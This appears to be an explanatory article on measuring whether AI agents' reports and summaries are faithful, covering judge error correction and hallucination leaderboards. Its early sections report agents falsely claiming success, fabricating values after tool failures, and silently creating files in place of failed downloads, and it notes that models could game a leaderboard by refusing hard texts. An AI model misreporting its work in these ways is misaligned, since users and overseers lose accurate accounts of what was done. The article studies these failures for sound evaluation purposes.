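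A claim about an outcome needs evidence from a check of that outcome, run on the right version and under the right conditions. *LEDGER* (2026) describes software that helps people find such evidence by linking each claim in a report to the actions, files and checks behind it. But a missing check doesn't make the claim false. Yang and colleagues didn't label a claim unfaithful just because the agent had run no test, since the code may show that a change does what the report says.

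Sometimes a program can inspect the result directly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions in which a program had compared the final database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 sessions, and in 616 of those (36%) they claimed success in their closing message. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Advani identified these messages by phrases such as "successfully". Such phrases can also describe a single step that did work, but a manual check of 100 of the messages confirmed 92.

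Language-model judges did badly at telling these false successes from real ones by reading the session. Guessing would rate a false success as more suspicious than a real one 50% of the time, and none of the five judges did so more than 65% of the time, even with the full task specification. They tended to trust confident closing language. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

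### Do these errors show an intent to mislead?

A mismatch between report and log shows that a claim is false or unsupported, but not why the agent made it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich state that their results don't show intent, and Smyth and colleagues use a definition that deliberately avoids the question. The acknowledgements that Yang and colleagues collected show that an agent can recognise the mismatch when it looks again, but not that it had recognised it when it wrote the report.

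Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for an innocent explanation in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, for values such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. With their main prompt, the model never gave a false answer or a false excuse when the tool reported an error, but it gave one in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. A model trying to hide failures would presumably also hide those the tool reports. Making the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, which also suggests that many of these errors occur because the model answers without first assessing the result.

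Other behaviour is harder to explain as an oversight. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that when agents couldn't download a file, they usually didn't tell the user, and many created their own file instead. The paper calls this deception, but the log would look the same if an agent created the file because the task calls for one, without intending to mislead the user.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because the scorer can't always tell whether the agent did the work. A model could learn to overclaim this way without intending to deceive anyone, though the researchers didn't test this. An experiment to test intent would have to keep the work and the log the same and vary what the agent could gain from a false report.

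## How should a score be corrected and reported when the judge makes mistakes?

A judge that misses some errors and raises some false alarms gives a support rate that is off by a predictable amount, so anyone who knows how often it makes each kind of mistake can calculate the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

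### The correction

Call a claim good if the source supports it and bad if it doesn't. The correction uses four quantities:

- p is the share of claims that are bad.
- q is the share of claims that the judge flags.
- s is the share of bad claims that the judge flags.
- f is the share of good claims that the judge flags (its false alarm rate).

The flagged claims consist of the bad ones that the judge catches and the good ones that it wrongly flags, so:

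q = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that s is larger than f, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

Suppose 5% of claims are bad, and the judge catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of good claims. It flags 4% of all claims correctly and 1.9% wrongly, or 5.9% in total. The correction recovers the true share: (5.9 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 5%. About two thirds of the flags are right (4 / 5.9).

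The uncorrected 5.9% is close to the truth only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. With these error rates, they cancel exactly when 9.1% of claims are bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that every imperfect judge has such a point. The judge overstates the share of bad claims below that point and understates it above. If a model had 20% bad claims, the judge would flag only 17.6%. That model would seem 11.7 points worse than the model with 5%, when the real gap is 15 points.

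The correction works for averages over many claims. It can't show which flags are wrong, and it makes no sense for a single short summary. If the judge flags none of a summary's 20 claims, the formula gives a corrected rate of −2.6%.

### From claims to whole summaries

If each summary has 20 claims and all errors are independent, 36% of summaries are faithful under the strict rule. The judge passes 30% of summaries, because each claim has a 94.1% chance of not being flagged (0.941²⁰). The two rates are close, but only 24% of summaries are both free of errors and passed by the judge (0.931²⁰). About one in five of the summaries that pass therefore contains an error, and about one in six of those that fail is correct.

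Real errors probably cluster, because a model that misreads a document can make several related mistakes about it. If a quarter of the summaries have 20% bad claims and the rest have none, the overall share of bad claims is still 5%, and the correction still recovers it. But 75% of summaries are now free of errors instead of 36%, and fewer than 1% of those that pass contain an error. An evaluator can't tell from a support rate alone how many summaries are safe to use, and has to check whole summaries by hand to find out.

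### Estimating s and f by hand

To estimate s and f, people label a sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge flags 118 of the 2,000 claims (5.9%) in 100 summaries of 20 claims each. People then check 200 of the claims at random and find ten bad ones. The judge flagged eight of these and four of the 190 good ones, so s is about 80% and f about 2.1%. The corrected share of bad claims is 4.9%.

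These estimates are rough. With only ten bad claims in the sample, s could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The uncertainty about f is smaller in absolute terms but affects the corrected share more, because f applies to nearly all the claims. The sample is consistent with an f of 0.8%, which would make the corrected share 6.4%, and with an f of 5.3%, which would make it 0.8%.

Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula. In the notation used here, with n claims judged and a hand-checked sample of g good and b bad claims, it is:

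Variance of p = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/g + p²s(1 − s)/b] / (s − f)²

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance, or 3.2 percentage points in the example. About 60% of the variance comes from f. For their published interval, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each hand-checked group. Otherwise a judge that wrongly flagged none of 50 good claims would count as never raising false alarms.

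Bad claims are rare in a random sample, so checking equal numbers of flagged and accepted claims can save work, but it badly distorts s and f unless the evaluator weights the two groups by their real sizes. Among 100 flagged claims, about 68 would be bad, and among 100 accepted claims, about one. Without weighting, the judge would seem to catch 99% of bad claims (68 of 69) and to flag 24% of good ones (32 of 131). Even after weighting, the result depends heavily on the one bad claim among those accepted.

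### Is the judge worth using at all?

People who can label 200 claims could also just report the share that they found to be bad. Prediction-powered inference, a newer alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction, starts from that share and uses the judge only to adjust it:

Estimate = bad share in the sample + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human labels, and in the example it is about 0.6. The judge flagged 6% of the sample and 5.9% of all claims, so the sample was slightly worse than average and the estimate falls from 5% to 4.9%. With a useless judge, λ would be near zero and the estimate would be almost the same as the human result.

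| Method | Bad claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 5.9% | ±1.0 |
| 200 human labels alone | 5.0% | ±3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.9% | ±3.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.9% | ±2.2 |

The margin for the uncorrected judge is small because it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. Here the uncorrected figure happens to be only 0.9 points too high, so it would usually be closer to the truth than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, but an evaluator can't know that without checking some claims by hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a finding from veterinary research that the correction can increase the average error.

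The Rogan–Gladen correction also does no better here than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for the corrected verdicts to beat an equal number of human labels used directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

An important advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the hand-checked claims can come from a set with a different share of bad claims, as long as s and f are the same there. An evaluator could therefore reuse an old sample or one with many bad claims. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the claims being scored, and in Lee and colleagues' simulations it became biased when the hand-checked set differed from the scored set.

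All these margins treat claims as independent. If errors cluster within summaries, 20 claims from one summary contain less information than 20 claims from different summaries. With a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same summary, checking all 20 claims in each of ten summaries would widen the margin for the human labels from 3.0 to 5.1 points. Checking two claims from each of 100 summaries would widen it to 3.2, but would take more work because somebody has to read 100 sources instead of ten.

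*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a method that allows for clustering. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar, for 65,704 pairs from 82 papers. In a hand-checked sample of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of the other 94. The interval comes from a simulation with three steps:

1. Draw 82 papers at random from the 82, so that some occur more than once and others not at all, and calculate the share of pairs that the model called similar.
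2. Draw new values of s and f that are consistent with the hand-checked counts.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the results after 10,000 repetitions. When scoring summaries, an evaluator would draw whole summaries, or whole source documents if several summaries share a source.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by s − f, so it magnifies mistakes in the inputs when s and f are close. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, give an example from an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. If an automatic check flags 10% of conversations and catches 20% of bad ones, the true share of bad conversations is 50% if the check never raises a false alarm and 33% if it wrongly flags 5% of good ones. They hadn't measured the false alarm rate, and their 20% was a share of recurring problems rather than of conversations,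 so they treat the result as an order of magnitude only.

The correction doesn't help when a check flags nothing, because with q = 0 the formula gives zero or less whatever s is. In one batch of 100 conversations, the agent's automatic check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The language-model judge was only part of the problem. In a set of 220 conversations it had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, and passed all 220. So s and f have to describe the whole pipeline that produces the score. For summaries, that includes the splitter, because a bad claim that the splitter leaves out never reaches the judge.

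The most serious problem is that s and f can change from one text or model to another. Judges accept claims that are absent from the source more often than claims that contradict it, so s falls if a new model invents more and misquotes less. Changes in f can also mislead. Suppose an evaluator measures s = 80% and f = 2% on one model's summaries and reuses these values for a second model. The second model paraphrases more, and the judge wrongly flags 6% of its good claims. If 5% of each model's claims are bad, the judge flags 5.9% of the first model's claims and 9.7% of the second's. The correction changes these figures to 5% and 9.9%, which widens the false gap and makes the second model seem about twice as bad as the first.

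Fiedler observed this with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points according to one judge, Mistral Large, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge alone, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
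| Rogan–Gladen, same s and f for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate s and f | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction puts the better model 33 points behind, and the true difference falls well outside its interval. The judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09), but it did better with Qwen's (0.38). Estimating s and f separately for each model removes the false confidence but leaves an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference correctly puts the better model ahead but overstates its lead.

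Fiedler therefore recommends reporting s − f for each model, and the difference in s − f between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference suggests that the models shouldn't share one correction, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. For the maths answers, the interval for the difference included zero, yet applying the shared correction still showed a clear winner between two nearly tied models. The data were exam answers rather than summaries, but the mathematics is the same for both.

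The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. If annotators overlook the same errors as the judge, the estimate of s will be too high and the corrected share of bad claims will be too low.

### What a panel of judges adds

Several judges can vote on each claim, but this helps less when they make the same mistakes. The table assumes a majority vote among three judges, each of which catches 80% of bad claims and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. In the third row, the judges make identical decisions on half of the claims and independent decisions on the rest.

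| Judges | Bad claims caught | Good claims flagged | Flags that are right | Passed 20-claim summaries that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 2.0% | 68% | 19% |
| Three, independent mistakes | 90% | 0.1% | 98% | 10% |
| Three, half shared | 85% | 1.1% | 81% | 15% |
| Three, identical mistakes | 80% | 2.0% | 68% | 19% |

Combining judges would almost eliminate false alarms if their errors were independent. Real judges' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the judges are trained on similar data and have trouble with the same claims. Adding a weak judge can also make the results worse, as in the test of decision models where a majority vote of three did worse than the best model alone.

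Other voting rules reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. If one flag out of three is enough to reject a claim, independent judges catch 99% of bad claims, but they also flag 5.9% of good ones, and fewer than half of the flags are right.

Averaging the judges' scores is different from voting. If each of three judges flags 5.9% of claims, their average is also 5.9%, even if their mistakes are independent. Averaging only moderates the differences between a strict judge and a lenient one, or between judges that favour different models.

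An evaluator can treat the panel as a single judge and measure its s and f on the same hand-checked sample, without guessing how far the judges' mistakes overlap.

### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has ranked models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. For the current version, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that the detector flags.

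When the new version opened, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced these.

With so many articles, the sampling error on 3.3% is only about 0.4 points, so chance explains very little of these differences. The main uncertainty is the detector, whose limitations led Tamber and colleagues to develop FaithJudge. Vectara's announcement doesn't include s or f, but if the detector is better than guessing, the lowest rate means that it wrongly flags at most 3.3% of Flash-Lite's good summaries. There is no such limit on how many bad summaries it misses. If it caught only half of them and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be 6.6% and 27%.

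Summary length also affects the score, because each summary gets a single verdict. If 1% of claims are wrong, 4.9% of five-claim summaries contain an error, but 14% of 15-claim summaries do. The leaderboard lists the average length of each model's summaries, and readers should check it before concluding that one model gets more of its claims wrong than another.

If a model declines to summarise an article, the article doesn't count towards its hallucination rate. A model could therefore improve its rate by refusing difficult texts. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95%.

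### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding treats unhelpful answers in the opposite way. Models answer questions about a document, summarise it or rewrite it, and a response counts as accurate only if every claim that needs support has it. The judges also decide whether the response addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. For example, a model asked for the main reasons why revenue fell might respond, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this response, but the response doesn't give the reasons.

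Google DeepMind (2024) started the ranking with three judges from different companies: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second version averages the scores of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Google DeepMind (2025) has handed management of the ranking to Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, which also holds the private test questions.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Each figure has a margin of about two points, so the last three are too close to rank.

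Cheng and colleagues also tested candidate judges on 320 responses with human labels. Their published precision and recall imply these error rates:

| Judge | Accuracy | Bad responses caught | Good responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the original prompt | 81% | 15% | 1% |

Plain accuracy favours Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts nearly everything. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose the new judges by a measure that weights both classes equally, but these judges still make many mistakes.

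On average, the two current judges catch 58% of bad responses and flag 22% of good ones. If these rates held for every model, a perfect model would score 78%, and a model with an error in every response would score 42%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini score 36.2% and 29.3%, both below that minimum. Either the filter for unhelpful answers removed many of their responses or the judges' error rates differ between models, and probably both. So it would be wrong to correct the ranking with these figures. The correction would also divide each score by 0.36, the difference between the two rates, which nearly triples every margin of error even before adding the uncertainty about the rates themselves.

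Both rankings are most useful for spotting large differences between models tested in the same way. Neither score estimates how many responses contain an error.

### What to report

Fiedler proposes a checklist for any evaluation that uses a judge. Adapted to summaries, with additions for the problems described here, a report of a score should state:

- the unit (claim, sentence or whole summary), the number of units, summaries and source documents, and the rules for outside knowledge and partial support
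- the model, version and prompt for both the splitter and the judge, and how a panel combines its verdicts
- the uncorrected share of flagged claims, the corrected share and the method of correction
- s and f with their intervals, the counts behind them, and which texts and annotators they come from
- for a comparison, s and f for each model separately
- a confidence interval, with a note on whether it includes the judge's mistakes and the clustering of claims
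- the treatment of refusals and unhelpful answers, along with the average length and coverage of the summaries

If s and f are close to each other, or differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.

For the 100 summaries in the earlier example, a short version could read:

> The judge flagged 118 of 2,000 claims (5.9%). Two people checked 200 random claims, two from each summary, and found ten bad ones. The judge had flagged eight of the ten bad claims and four of the 190 good ones. Using prediction-powered inference, we estimate that 4.9% of all the claims are bad, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7%. The model summarised all 100 documents. We did not measure coverage.
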